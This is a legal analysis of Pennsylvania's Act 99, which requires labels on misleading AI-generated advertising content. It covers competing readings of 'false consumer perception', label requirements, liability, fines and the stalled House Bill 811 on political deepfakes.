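The "nature" of goods or services is what they are. A wool coat differs in nature from a polyester one, and a hotel with a swimming pool from one without. The word probably also covers what a product does. If a lifelike AI-generated woman in an ad claims that a cream cleared her skin in a week, viewers mistake her for a real person and also conclude that the cream has worked for at least one person.

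It is harder to tell whether Act 99's clause covers size and quality. The Lanham Act, the federal law under which businesses sue each other over false advertising, lists "characteristics" and "qualities" separately from "nature". The Consumer Protection Law lists false claims about ingredients, benefits and quantities. Act 99's clause uses none of those words. A shop whose AI picture makes a suitcase look twice as big could therefore argue that the picture misrepresents the suitcase's size but not its nature. The argument isn't absurd, but a court would probably reject it because it would exempt many of the misleading pictures that the bill's supporters had in mind.

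"Origin" ordinarily means where goods come from or who made them. An egg company would create a false perception of origin if it used AI to show its factory-farmed eggs in a green Lancaster County farmyard. A builder could do the same for services by filling a web gallery with AI-generated kitchens that customers believe the firm built. BillTrack50 used the word differently when it described the original bill as ensuring transparency about the origin of AI-generated content. In the enacted clause, "origin" refers to the goods or services, so the use of AI to make a picture of a coat does not, on its face, bear on the coat's origin.

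Goods have "authenticity" if they are what the seller presents them as. A reseller who uses AI to add a designer's stamp to a photograph of a copied handbag creates a false perception of authenticity. Here too, grammatically, the word refers to the goods. But because people also call photographs authentic or fake, it is the most useful word for anyone who wants the clause to cover accurate AI pictures.

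### O'Neill's two readings

Libby O'Neill, who wrote the Loeb & Loeb comment the day after the signing, describes two readings of "false". On the broad reading, an advertiser needs a label whenever it uses AI to depict the product. On the narrow reading, it needs one only if the ad also misrepresents the product in some way "beyond the bare fact that AI was used".

The broad reading depends on what people assume about realistic pictures. Someone who sees a lifelike image of a coat on a shop's website assumes that someone photographed a real coat. If AI generated the image, that assumption is false, even if the colour, cut and fabric are all correct.

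Even the broad reading would leave a lot of AI content unlabelled. It would not cover AI music, an AI-generated street or an AI model wearing a real coat, because none of these depicts the product. Governor Shapiro's description of the law is broader still, and would require a label on any ad that used AI. Unlike O'Neill's broad reading, his gives the words "false consumer perception" no effect, so a court would almost certainly reject it.

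The text still fits the narrow reading better, because the clause concerns perceptions of the goods. A shopper who mistakes an accurate AI picture of a coat for a photograph is not misled about the coat itself. Pennsylvania courts may also consider that the Act's official name includes the word "Deceptive".

The drafting history also supports the narrow reading, because legislators replaced a general AI label requirement with this clause. New York requires disclosure for the "mere use" of an AI-generated human likeness in a commercial ad, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). Pennsylvania's legislators could have written a similar rule for AI-generated products, but they made the duty conditional on a false perception.

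A supporter of the broad reading might answer that the shopper does have a false belief about the goods, because she thinks the coat in the picture exists. This argument is weak for a shop with a rack of identical coats, since such coats do exist and the shopper is wrong only about whether one of them was photographed. The argument is much stronger for a furniture maker who takes orders from AI pictures before building anything. Customers may believe that the sofa is already in production and that somebody has sat on it. Those beliefs are about the sofa itself, so the maker might need a label even on the narrow reading.

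### What the Act adds to the older laws on deception

O'Neill notes that the text doesn't clearly support a broad reading, but she also sees a problem with the narrow one. An ad that misrepresents a product is probably unlawful already, and a label about AI would not fix the misrepresentation. Because the Act preserves other legal remedies, an advertiser that adds the label could still face a case under the older laws. If she is right, the narrow reading has the odd result of requiring labels only on ads that businesses must not run even with a label.

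Her claim that such ads are already unlawful is mostly right. The Consumer Protection Law's catch-all provision is broad, and the federal ban on deceptive conduct "applies equally" to AI in advertising, according to Patton (2025) in *Advertising and Marketing 2025*, a guide for lawyers. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reported in July that state attorneys general were using long-standing consumer protection and advertising laws to police AI products.

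Act 99 may go further than older laws, though, by covering false impressions that do not matter to buyers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), comparing New York's label law with general deception law, notes that under the general law an enforcement agency has to show a material misrepresentation, meaning one that could affect a consumer's choice. Act 99's clause has no such condition. Suppose a paint company uses AI to show its paint being mixed in a Victorian brick works when it comes from a modern plant next door. If buyers do not care which building it comes from, the older laws may not apply, but the ad still creates a false perception of the paint's origin and may need a label. Few cases will be like this, since advertisers seldom pay for pictures of things that buyers don't care about. A court might also decide that Act 99 covers only material false impressions.

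O'Neill is also right, in most cases, that a label would not fix the ad. A shopper who reads that AI modified a picture of a suitcase may become suspicious but still does not know how big the suitcase is. The Federal Trade Commission has long told advertisers that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot correct a false one.

A label can fix the problem when the product is made by AI. Suppose a print shop sells AI-generated watercolours and advertises them with faithful pictures, and shoppers assume that an artist painted them. Their perception of the goods' origin is false, which meets the test even on the narrow reading. A statement that the ad contains AI-generated content gives them roughly the information they lack. The same could be true of AI-written songs, greeting cards or children's books. In these cases the Act usefully adds to the older laws, because it is harder to accuse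 a seller of deception for staying silent about how it made a picture than for lying about it.

Act 99 preserves remedies under older laws, so disclosure is no defence to claims under them, but this affects the two readings differently. A business that attaches a proper label has done what Act 99 requires. On the broad reading, if its AI picture is accurate, it is probably not liable under the older laws either. On the narrow reading, it can still be liable for deceiving its customers.

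The narrow reading also gives businesses a reason to avoid the label. If only misleading ads need one, a business that adds it comes close to admitting that its ad is misleading, and a customer's lawyer could try to use that in a lawsuit. The sensible response would be to correct the misleading picture. A more cautious business might label everything it makes with AI so that the label doesn't suggest that any particular ad is misleading. If many businesses did this, consumers would see something close to the general AI label that the legislature decided not to require.

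On the narrow reading, prosecutors would gain little from the Act. They would have to prove that the ad created a false impression, as they already do, and that AI generated or significantly modified the content, that the label was missing, and that the advertiser acted at least recklessly. A prosecutor who could prove all of that could usually bring a simpler case under the Consumer Protection Law. The Act might allow an additional fine, and some business owners who have never thought about general deception law may notice a new rule on AI pictures.

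On the broad reading, the Act adds much more, because it entitles shoppers to know that a realistic picture of a product is not a photograph, which no older law does. The required label also suits this purpose, which is probably the best argument for the broad reading. The label discloses that AI generated or modified the content, so it corrects the mistake of taking an accurate AI picture for a photograph, but it hardly helps someone who has the wrong idea of a suitcase's size.

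A related argument against the narrow reading is weak. The argument is that "origin" and "authenticity" would add little on that reading, because "nature" already covers most ways of misrepresenting a product, and Pennsylvania's rules for interpreting statutes favour readings that give every provision some effect. But the eggs and the copied handbag show that both words have ordinary commercial meanings that fit the narrow reading well.

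The overlap with the older laws is a somewhat better reason to doubt the narrow reading, because legislators presumably meant to change something, but they often pass laws that overlap. The Consumer Protection Law's catch-all covers much of what the earlier items on its list already prohibit, and courts have not concluded that those items must mean something else. A court would more likely adopt the narrow reading, given the clause's grammar and history, but an advertiser would be unwise to rely on that before a court has ruled.

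### What legislators said about the test

The bill's sponsor, Nick Pisciottano, has described the test in both broad and narrow terms. According to Loeb & Loeb, he said on the Senate floor that Pennsylvanians deserve to know whether a person or AI created the ads they see, and that the bill would require advertisers who use synthetic content to disclose it. In a CBS News article that WHYY quotes, he said an AI-generated ad on Facebook would need "a disclaimer at the bottom". Taken literally, both statements go further than even O'Neill's broad reading, because they would cover an ad whose only AI content was the music.

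One of his press releases comes closer to the broad reading, with the example of an AI-made picture that might persuade shoppers they are looking at "an actual product". The shoppers' mistake is to think the thing in the picture is real, and nothing suggests that the picture must also be inaccurate. But "an actual product" could also mean a product that exists. If Pisciottano was thinking of a scammer advertising a gadget nobody has ever made, his example fits the narrow reading equally well. His office's May 2026 release, from the Pennsylvania Senate, includes both ideas, describing the bill as a safeguard against fraud and misrepresentation and quoting him on people's right to know when AI has generated what they are seeing.

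In his more careful statements, Pisciottano repeats the Act's wording without explaining it. Stanciuc reports that after the final vote, Pisciottano said consumers should be told when a business uses AI to give "a false impression about a product or service". He later told WHYY much the same. These remarks rule out a label on every AI ad, but they do not settle whether an accurate AI picture creates a false impression, since a supporter of the broad reading thinks it does.

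O'Neill contrasts his statements with that of an unnamed co-sponsor, who described the bill as aimed at AI content that makes a product "appear better than it is". The co-sponsor was probably one of the fourteen senators who joined Pisciottano on the original bill. One of them, Tracy Pennycuick, said something similar in KYW Newsradio's *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to mark AI-generated videos, images in advertisements*, but she was only repeating the bill's wording, so her remark does not show that she was the co-sponsor O'Neill quoted.

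Under the co-sponsor's standard, an accurate AI picture needs no label, but the standard is stricter than the older laws about exaggeration. Almost every ad makes its product look better than it is, and general deception law tolerates some of this as puffery, meaning vague praise that no sensible buyer relies on. It treats specific claims differently. In *Commonwealth v. Golden Gate National Senior Care* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let the attorney general pursue a nursing home company over advertised promises such as clean linen, which the company had argued were puffery. An AI picture of a slightly too glossy apple is closer to puffery than to a specific promise, but it might still need a label under the co-sponsor's standard.

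The senator who objected that the bill "does not tell us false as compared to what" had found a real problem with this standard. Studio lighting and food styling already make a hamburger look better in a professional photograph than the one customers get. If an AI picture looks no better than that photograph, it is false compared with the actual hamburger, but not compared with the ad the restaurant would otherwise have run. The Act seems to call for a comparison with the product itself, since it refers to the goods being advertised. A restaurant may therefore need a label on the AI picture but not on an equally flattering photograph.

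Loeb & Loeb notes that neither chamber amended the language after the objection. Legislators may have thought the answer was obvious, or preferred a vague clause that supporters of both readings could vote for. The nearly unanimous Senate vote fits either explanation. O'Neill told WHYY that what the law provides and "what its goal might be could be different things".

Pennsylvania courts might not consider any of these remarks. Under the state's Statutory Construction Act of 1972, judges must follow the words of a statute if they are clear. Judges may turn to other evidence only if the words are not explicit. This evidence includes the problem that legislators wanted to solve, earlier law on the subject, the consequences of each reading and the "contemporaneous legislative history". A judge would therefore have to find the clause ambiguous before considering the remarks. That would not be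 difficult, since a specialist lawyer found two readings of the clause within a day of the signing.

Even then, the remarks would probably carry limited weight. Pennsylvania courts have long been wary of statements by individual legislators, because members who vote for the same words may understand them differently. A sponsor's floor explanation is more useful than a press release, since colleagues may have relied on it when they voted. Interviews after the signing are the least useful, because they cannot have influenced anyone's vote. The May 2026 amendment is better evidence than any of these, since both chambers then passed the bill in its narrower form.

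Courts may also consider how officials have interpreted a statute, so guidance from the attorney general could influence their reading. Without it, enforcement may vary by county, because each of Pennsylvania's 67 counties has its own district attorney. One could bring a case on the broad reading while another considered the same picture harmless.

### A restaurant's AI picture

The Philadelphia restaurants that customers accused of using AI food pictures are a good test of the two readings. Suppose a restaurant uses a realistic, unlabelled AI-generated picture to advertise a plate of six potato pierogies. The picture might show the plate as served, nine pierogies instead of six, or lobster pierogies that the restaurant has never sold.

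| What the AI picture shows | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Older deception laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six potato pierogies, as served | Label needed | No label needed | Probably lawful |
| Nine potato pierogies | Label needed | Label needed if "nature" includes portion size | Probably unlawful, even with a label |
| Lobster pierogies, not on the menu | Label needed | Label needed | Probably unlawful, even with a label |

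The two readings clearly disagree only about the accurate picture. On the broad reading, it creates a false perception because diners believe they are looking at food somebody cooked, when nobody did. On the narrow reading, it does not, because diners expect six potato pierogies with onions and get them. The picture doesn't have to match every plate exactly, because no photograph does.

Many of the complaints that WHYY collected fit the broad reading. One commenter could not see why a restaurant would not want to show off its own food, and another objected to using AI "instead of actually taking pictures". Neither complained of receiving something different from the picture. But Djour Philly, an Instagram food reviewer who refuses restaurant ads with AI-generated images, told WHYY that diners cannot decide where to eat if even "the initial look of the place" is false. Using AI to invent a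 restaurant's dining room would probably misrepresent the service on either reading.

The broad reading could also become less persuasive over time, because it assumes that diners take realistic food pictures for photographs. Once enough restaurants use AI, diners may stop assuming this, and an accurate AI picture would then create no false perception even without a label. Some customers in Philadelphia already accuse restaurants of using AI, even when the restaurants deny it.

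The picture of nine pierogies misleads diners about how much food they will get. The Consumer Protection Law specifically bans claims that goods have quantities they do not have, so the restaurant is probably breaking the law already. Adding the AI label would satisfy Act 99, but it would not tell diners that the plate has only six pierogies, and the attorney general could still bring a case under the older law. A court could also limit "nature" to the kind of food, though this is less likely. The narrow reading would then not require a label, since the restaurant does serve potato pierogies.

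The picture of the lobster pierogies misrepresents the nature of the food on any reading. The Consumer Protection Law also bans advertising goods with no intention of selling them as advertised. The label might make a diner wonder whether the dish exists, but the diner would not learn from it that the kitchen has never made the dish.

The restaurant can cheaply label the accurate picture or replace it with a photograph of a real plate. A label isn't enough for the other two, so the restaurant has to change the picture or the menu. WHYY suggests that from 21 December restaurants may no longer be able to deny using AI. On the narrow reading, a restaurant can still leave AI pictures unlabelled if they match its food, although lying to customers who ask about them could separately get it into trouble under the older laws.

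## The label, who is responsible for it, and the $3,000 fine

Act 99 requires the label to state that the ad "contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence", as quoted by Loeb & Loeb. A restaurant that decides to label its AI picture therefore cannot just print "serving suggestion" underneath.

### Wording and placement

The Act prescribes the information the label must give consumers, but probably not the exact words. A court might well accept "This ad contains images made with artificial intelligence". A hashtag or a small badge reading "AI" is riskier, because neither states that the ad contains AI content. "Digitally enhanced" is also riskier, because it doesn't mention AI. A business has little reason to use other wording, since the statutory wording fits any ad. It covers both modified and generated content, and the advertiser doesn't have to identify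 which part of the ad AI made.

The timing rule is awkwardly worded. According to WPXI, the label must appear "in the first instance whenever the synthetic content is presented to the consumer". This could mean each consumer needs to see the label only once, but a shop that buys a billboard cannot know who has already seen its ad. In practice, the shop has to label every showing, starting when the AI content first appears. A disclaimer at the end of a video comes too late if the AI picture was at the beginning. On a shopping site, consumers often see a preview picture before they open the product page, so the preview may need the label too.

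The label must also be in the same medium as the synthetic content, so a radio ad cannot send listeners to a website for the disclosure. A caption under an AI picture on social media may not qualify, because the caption is text and the picture is an image. A label inside the picture avoids the problem. If a video has an AI voice over real footage, the "medium" could be the whole video or only its sound, so a cautious advertiser would put the label on screen and have the narrator read it aloud.

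Where technically feasible, the label must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Ink on a brochure meets this standard. For digital ads, the advertiser should make the label part of the image or video file, because viewers can switch off separate captions and a website can omit text that sits beside a picture. Even then, people can crop out a label in the corner or use AI editing tools to erase one from the middle. Because the law says "technically feasible", a court is unlikely to require a label that nobody could remove. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but they could only supplement the visible label.

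### Labels for a radio spot, a video and a brochure

The Act sets general standards of clarity for audio, screen and print. Stanciuc mentions no minimum volume, duration or type size, so advertisers have to judge these for themselves.

Suppose a record company advertises an album of AI-generated folk songs in a 30-second radio spot, which opens with a song that listeners take for the work of a human band. The announcer could say, "This advertisement contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence." At a normal pace, that takes about five seconds, a sixth of the spot. The announcer has to say it before the song or over its opening bars. Rushing through it at the end, as announcers often do with car loan terms, would not comply because the label would come too late and be read too fast.

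A print shop might make a 15-second video for phones in which an AI-generated hand paints a watercolour, although AI made all the pictures the shop sells. The shop should put the same sentence on screen as soon as the hand appears. Viewers who read three words a second, a comfortable pace for subtitles, need four seconds for it. If the shot of the hand lasts only two seconds, the sentence has to stay on screen into the next shot. White letters would be hard to read against pale watercolour paper, even if they stayed on screen longer.

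In a brochure for children's books with AI illustrations, the publisher could print the sentence in dark type on a plain background, directly under the first sample illustration. If that illustration is on the cover, the label belongs there too, not in the small print at the back. One label may be enough for the whole brochure, since it refers to "the advertisement". But people often open brochures in the middle, so labelling every illustration is safer.

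AI made the product itself in all three examples, so the label is enough. If an ad misleads in other ways, the label is no defence under the older laws.

A business might print brochures in November, before the Act takes effect, and hand them out in January. It could argue that it created the ad while unlabelled ads were still legal, and that the Act forbids only the combination of creating and disseminating an ad. A court might not accept this, since the brochures would still mislead customers in January. Adding the label with a sticker would be a cheap precaution, and a sticker may be as permanent a label as is technically feasible on brochures already printed.

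### The business, its agency and the media

The Act applies to an "advertiser" that misleads consumers in this way without a label. Under the clause WPXI quotes, the advertiser may not "create and disseminate" such an ad or cause others to do so.

The business selling the product is the most obvious advertiser. It cannot avoid responsibility by hiring others, because a business that commissions an ad and pays to run it has caused both its creation and dissemination. It also doesn't matter who made the AI picture, so a shop that puts a manufacturer's AI picture into its own flyer has created an ad that uses synthetic content. But if the shop only hangs up the manufacturer's finished poster, it has a good argument that the manufacturer created the ad.

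An advertising agency may create and place an ad, so its conduct fits the clause. But the law uses the word "advertiser", which ordinarily means the company with something to sell. A court that followed that meaning would hold the client responsible, not the agency. The agency could still face a federal case, because the Federal Trade Commission pursues agencies that helped make an ad they knew, or should have known, was deceptive. A client can also write a contract that makes the agency pay if it conceals its use of AI.

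Newspapers, broadcasters and online platforms usually run ads that others created, so the word "and" in "create and disseminate" probably protects them. Under the 2024 House bill, however, a newspaper could have committed a violation just by publishing someone else's ad.

Act 99 does not seem to have a media exemption like the one the Altoona Mirror reports in House Bill 95. The act's three exemptions all depend on the ad's content, not on who carries it.

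The media may have lost some protection when Act 99 was made a separate statute. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law* (1968) exempts from its main ban broadcasters, newspapers and internet service providers that publish a deceptive ad in good faith, without knowing that it is deceptive. Senate Bill 806 originally amended that law, so those exclusions would presumably have applied to its label rule, but they do not automatically apply to a standalone act.

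This matters most to media companies that also make ads, such as local newspapers and radio stations, which often design them for small businesses that have no agency. If a newspaper's designer uses AI to make a florist's bouquets look fuller and the newspaper prints the ad, the newspaper has both created and disseminated it. The newspaper would have to argue that the florist is the only advertiser, or that it did not know the picture was misleading.

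Online platforms have a similar problem if they offer tools that generate ad pictures automatically. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for material their users provide, but it probably does not cover a picture made by the platform's own software. The florist may also be liable, because by switching on such a tool and paying for the ad, it has arguably caused the creation of pictures it may never have looked at.

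WHYY reported on 9 November that it was still unclear who is responsible under the Act. The clause is fairly clear about sellers that order their own ads and newspapers that only print them, but agencies and platforms with AI tools have more reason to worry.

### What the advertiser must know

Stanciuc reports that an advertiser must not "knowingly, recklessly or wilfully" run a misleading AI ad without the label. The clause WPXI quotes contains none of those words, so taken alone it would make a business liable for an honest mistake.

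The two accounts are compatible if the words come from another provision of the Act, such as the one on when officials can sue. This is the most likely explanation, because the phrase sounds more like a statute than a journalist's paraphrase. Earlier versions of the rule, including the 2024 House bill, also required a guilty state of mind.

Pennsylvania's Crimes Code defines "knowingly", "wilfully" and "recklessly" for criminal cases, and a court could borrow those definitions for this civil law. People act knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing, or practically certain of its result. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under the code, acting knowingly generally counts as acting wilfully, so "wilfully" adds little here. Prosecutors would normally try to prove recklessness, because it is the easiest of the three. Carelessness is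 not enough, since someone who never thought about a risk has not consciously disregarded it.

Suppose a florist buys pictures of her bouquets from a freelancer, who has secretly used AI to double the number of roses. If she has no reason to suspect this, she has not acted knowingly or recklessly. If she notices that the bouquets look much fuller than hers and uses the pictures in an ad without asking, she is probably reckless. Once a customer complains and the freelancer admits using AI, she knows, and running the ad any longer is harder to defend.

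The law is less clear if she knows AI changed the picture but sincerely believes the result is accurate. If the state-of-mind requirement applies to the whole violation, prosecutors must also show that she knew consumers might get a false impression of the bouquets, or disregarded that risk. If it applies only to running the ad, her belief is no defence. The first interpretation is fairer, especially while lawyers disagree about what a false consumer perception is. A business relying on that interpretation would benefit from keeping a record of why it thought its picture was accurate.

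### The fine and how courts might count it

Besides the fine, officials can seek attorney fees, court costs and an injunction ordering that the ad stop running. Stanciuc does not specify whether the $3,000 maximum fine applies to each ad, each showing or each case.

The bill-tracking website PolicyRisk describes the fine in an automated summary as $3,000 "per violation". This is weak evidence, because no other account of the Act uses the phrase. Even if the summary is right, a court would have to decide what counts as one violation.

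The answer could greatly change the penalty. Suppose a furniture chain runs four misleading AI videos without labels, each video gets 25,000 views, and 50 consumers buy a sofa as a result.

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole case | 1 | $3,000 |
| Each ad | 4 | $12,000 |
| Each misled buyer | 50 | $150,000 |
| Each showing | 100,000 | $300 million |

Counting each ad as one violation best fits the main clause, which forbids an advertiser to create and disseminate "an advertisement". By that count, the chain's four ads would be four violations, however many people saw them. But the label must appear whenever an advertiser presents the AI content to a consumer, so a prosecutor could argue that each unlabelled showing is a new violation.

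The federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981). It counted every letter in a mass mailing as a separate violation of a Federal Trade Commission order and upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. The case concerned a federal law and does not bind a state court interpreting Act 99, but it suggests how a court might avoid an absurd total. Because $3,000 is only the maximum, a judge who counted each showing as a separate violation could impose a few cents for each. The state and federal constitutions also forbid excessive fines.

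Counting each ad separately can also produce odd results. If a platform's software turns one AI picture into 40 slightly different ads, the maximum fine rises from $3,000 to $120,000, although the shop made only one decision.

If the limit applies to the whole case, a large company could treat the fine as a minor cost of advertising. The other remedies would then matter more. A contested case that took a government lawyer 60 hours, at $300 an hour, would add $18,000 in fees. An injunction could force a company to withdraw an expensive campaign halfway through. Stanciuc doesn't mention a higher fine for repeat offenders, which New York's law has.

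WHYY also described enforcement as an open question in November, and coverage of the Act has not mentioned any guidance from the attorney general. The Consumer Protection Law lets the attorney general make detailed rules, but it is uncertain whether Act 99 gives the same power. Informal guidance, such as sample labels or a statement on how the office will count violations, would still help, though it would not bind the courts or the district attorneys.

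### Lawsuits by customers

The Consumer Protection Law gives officials many of the same powers as Act 99, but it also lets customers sue. The table compares the two.

| | Act 99 | Consumer Protection Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Attorney general and district attorneys | The same officials, and customers who lost money |
| Maximum fine | $3,000, unit uncertain | $1,000 per violation, or $3,000 if the victim is 60 or older |
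| State of mind needed for a fine | Recklessness, according to Stanciuc | Wilfulness |
| Money for customers | Uncertain | Restitution, or damages of up to three times the loss |

Act 99 gives prosecutors one advantage over the older law. The older law allows a civil fine only for a wilful violation, but under Act 99 recklessness seems to be enough. A prosecutor could therefore use Act 99 to fine the florist who suspected that her pictures were wrong and didn't ask. Under the older law, the prosecutor could get restitution for her customers and an order for her to stop, but might not get a fine.

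Customers almost certainly cannot sue under Act 99 itself, because the May amendment that Riggleman supported left enforcement to public officials. PolicyRisk reports that the Senate amended the bill again on 10 June, but Stanciuc's account of the enacted version names the same officials. Pennsylvania courts sometimes allow private lawsuits under a statute that does not mention them, but only if there is good reason to think legislators wanted them. Legislators removed private lawsuits from this bill while rewriting it, which is strong evidence that they did not want them.

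PolicyRisk's summary lists damages among the things a court can award, but Stanciuc does not mention them. If the summary is correct, the attorney general might be able to recover money for misled customers, but those customers would still depend on an official to bring the case.

A misled customer can sue under the older law instead. FindLaw notes that this law bans deceptive claims about geographic origin, so someone who bought eggs because of an AI picture of a Lancaster County farm may have a case without mentioning AI. The buyer must have bought the product mainly for personal, family or household use, relied on the deception and lost money because of it. A buyer who wins can recover at least $100, even if the loss was smaller. For larger purchases the court can triple the loss, so a customer who lost $2,400 on a sofa could recover up to $7,200, more than twice the fine that Stanciuc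 reports for Act 99.

The customer may not have to show what the business knew, either. In *Gregg v. Ameriprise Financial* (2021), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that consumers suing under the law's catch-all provision need not prove that the seller meant to deceive them or was careless. The florist who innocently used her freelancer's pictures would probably avoid a fine under Act 99, but a customer who received half the roses could still sue her.

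A missing label might help such a customer as evidence, because a lawyer could argue that the business broke a law meant to prevent this deception. But a customer who received what the picture showed has lost nothing, and would have no claim merely because the business didn't disclose that AI made the picture.

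## What Pennsylvania law says about AI in political ads

No Pennsylvania law requires campaigns to label AI-generated ads, and none specifically forbids a campaign from showing an opponent saying something he never said. The state House unanimously passed a bill to change that in 2025, House Bill 811, but it stalled in the Senate. State and federal laws on fraud, robocalls and federal candidates each cover part of the problem, and the largest online platforms have their own labelling rules. None of those laws clearly applied to the attack ad that Stacy Garrity's campaign released against Governor Josh Shapiro in October 2026.

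### The Garrity ad

Garrity, the state treasurer, was the Republican candidate for governor. CBS News described her ad as AI-generated, and a still published with Roach's report shows the deepfake of Shapiro. According to Roach, the ad had raised questions by the last week of the campaign about whether campaigns may legally use deepfakes. Pennsylvania law allowed campaigns to use them with or without a label.

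Garrity's campaign had used AI pictures of Shapiro before. WPSU (2025) described a cartoonish one from October 2025 that shows him holding a to-do list with a red cross next to the overdue state budget and a green tick next to another out-of-state fundraiser. Another picture from that autumn showed him in front of the Hollywood sign with a "Newsom Shapiro 2028" placard. The campaign called it parody and said it was clearly not a real photograph. Shapiro's spokesperson, Manuel Bonder, called it "yet another example of the Garrity campaign's tenuous grasp on reality".

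In *Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks*, Huangpu reported this exchange in March 2026, along with the Garrity campaign's AI policy. The campaign said it would not produce anything that misled viewers into believing "something is real when it is not". The cartoon easily meets that standard. A realistic deepfake of the governor is harder to reconcile with it, unless the ad made clear that the footage was fake.

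Money may help explain why the campaign used AI. In September, Wolfson (2026) reported in *Have you seen a Garrity ad?* that Shapiro had spent $13.5 million on television ads and Garrity $204,000. AI footage needs no film crew, and a striking fake can attract free news coverage, as this one did. Smaller campaigns also use AI to save money. Lindsay Krug, a candidate for the state House, told Huangpu that she had generated her campaign photo to avoid paying for a photo shoot.

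### Applying Act 99 to the ad

Act 99 was not yet in force in October. If a campaign ran the same ad next year, the deepfake would count as synthetic content because AI generated it, but the ad would not need a label. It asks people to vote against Shapiro and advertises no goods or services, so it cannot create a false consumer perception. Asking for donations at the end would not change this, because the campaign would still not be selling anything.

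An attack ad could mislead people about goods and still not need a label, because it would not be advertising those goods. For example, a campaign might use AI to show empty shelves in Pennsylvania's state-run liquor stores.

The exemptions therefore don't matter for the Garrity ad. If a court did consider them, any words the deepfake invented for Shapiro would weaken the campaign's claim to the exemption for commentary and criticism, because inventing a statement is different from criticising one.

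### What House Bill 811 would have required

Supporters of such bills most often mention a January 2024 robocall that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary and save their votes for November. State representatives Tarik Khan, a Democrat, and Rob Mercuri, a Republican, proposed House Bill 2079 to penalize AI impersonation of candidates, according to FOX43. That bill did not become law. Khan tried again in March 2025 with House Bill 811, the Fraudulent Misrepresentation of a Candidate Prevention Act, with Republican Jeremy Shaffer as lead cosponsor.

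Under the June 2025 version of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's bill, a campaign would be liable if it "knowingly and intentionally" put out a campaign ad containing an undisclosed deepfake within 90 days before an election. The original bill covered AI impersonations meant to misrepresent a candidate's words, actions or beliefs. A House committee replaced that language with the definition of a deepfake, which depends on whether a reasonable person would believe the depiction. A candidate who sued would therefore probably have to prove only that a rival knowingly ran a realistic fake, not that the rival meant to mislead voters.

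This standard is still harder to meet than the one in Act 99, which seems to cover reckless advertisers as well. Suppose a volunteer sends a campaign a clip of its opponent, and the staff suspect it is fake but run it without checking. The campaign might escape liability under House Bill 811 because it did not know the clip was fake, while a business that did the same with a product picture could be fined under Act 99.

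The bill covers candidates, parties, political committees, companies, other organisations and foreign governments, and people working for them. A voter who makes and posts a deepfake on their own is not covered. Broadcasters and newspapers that carry someone else's ad are exempt, as are online services and AI tool developers.

On a literal reading, the bill's 90-day window would cover about half of each year. The bill refers to "an election" without specifying that the candidate in the deepfake must be on the ballot, and Pennsylvania votes every spring and every November. For the 2026 midterms, the window opened on 5 August.

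#### Disclosure and parody

A campaign could legally run a deepfake of its opponent if it told the audience that the ad contains deepfake content made "to depict speech or conduct that did not occur". This disclosure is much blunter than the Act 99 label, which states only that AI modified or generated some of the content.

The disclosure would also take up much more of the ad. In a video, it would have to stay on screen throughout, and someone would have to read it aloud at the beginning and the end. The suggested sentence is about 20 words long and takes roughly eight seconds to read clearly, so the two readings would fill more than half of a 30-second commercial. Few campaigns would pay for that, so the rule might keep most deepfakes out of short video ads even though it permits them. A still image would need only written text.

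A labelled ad would also have to carry embedded data on who created the deepfake, who edited it and what technology they used, in a form that reveals tampering. Written consent from the candidate shown would be a complete defence.

House Bill 811 has a narrower parody exemption than Act 99, covering only satire and parody that depend on a person's skill at impersonation. AI parody has no exemption of its own, but it would need a disclosure only if realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. Garrity's cartoon of Shapiro with the to-do list would not need one, but a lifelike fake speech would, even if the campaign meant it as a joke.

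#### Lawsuits and penalties

Only public officials can enforce Act 99, while House Bill 811 would leave enforcement to candidates. A candidate harmed by a deepfake could sue for punitive damages, legal fees and an order to stop the ad. The judge could also have the ad taken down while the case was pending, which would probably be the most important remedy for a candidate two weeks before an election. Voters could not sue, and the bill gives the attorney general no role. It lets judges penalise those who bring frivolous lawsuits, to discourage candidates from suing to harass their rivals.

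The court could also impose a civil penalty for each day the ad ran. The maximum depends on the office the candidate in the deepfake is seeking, and it doubles for super PACs, which are political committees that spend independently of candidates.

| Office | Maximum per ad per day | Maximum for a super PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Local | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| State | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Federal, including president | $250,000 | $500,000 |

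If the bill had been law, it would have covered Garrity's campaign, and her ad came within the 90-day window. Whether the ad broke the law would have depended on whether the deepfake was realistic enough and whether the ad carried the disclosure. A single unlabelled ad that ran for the last 14 days of the campaign could have cost up to $700,000 in penalties, more than three times what Garrity had reportedly spent on television by September.

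### The arguments over House Bill 811

Supporters argued that voters can no longer rely on what they see. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania’s House passed a bill to bar AI deepfakes in election campaigns*, Khan said it was "becoming so hard to tell what is real". In Government Technology's *Pennsylvania lawmakers mull bill to fight AI faked political ads*, Shaffer worried about trust in politics, which he described as already low. Delaware Valley News' *PA State Reps Voice Opinion On AI Generated Campaign Ads* (2024), an op-ed by state representatives, added that the damage is hard to undo once people have seen a fake. That is a good argument for fast court orders, since an ordinary lawsuit would rarely finish before the vote.

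The main objection to such laws is that they restrict political speech. In 2021, a bill to ban deepfakes from political ads met opposition in the state legislature on free speech grounds, according to the Pennsylvania news site The Keystone. House Bill 811 partly addresses this objection by allowing deepfakes that carry a disclosure. Minnesota and Texas, by contrast, ban political deepfakes outright for a period before an election, as Huangpu notes.

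State representative Bob Merski gave a more direct answer about an earlier version of the proposal. In remarks quoted by the Pennsylvania House, he accepted that the First Amendment broadly protects political speech but said that it does not cover fraud. Fraud ordinarily involves an intent to deceive, so his argument suited a bill that required an intent to misrepresent the candidate. It is weaker for the amended bill, because a campaign could break the new rule by forgetting to label a realistic joke.

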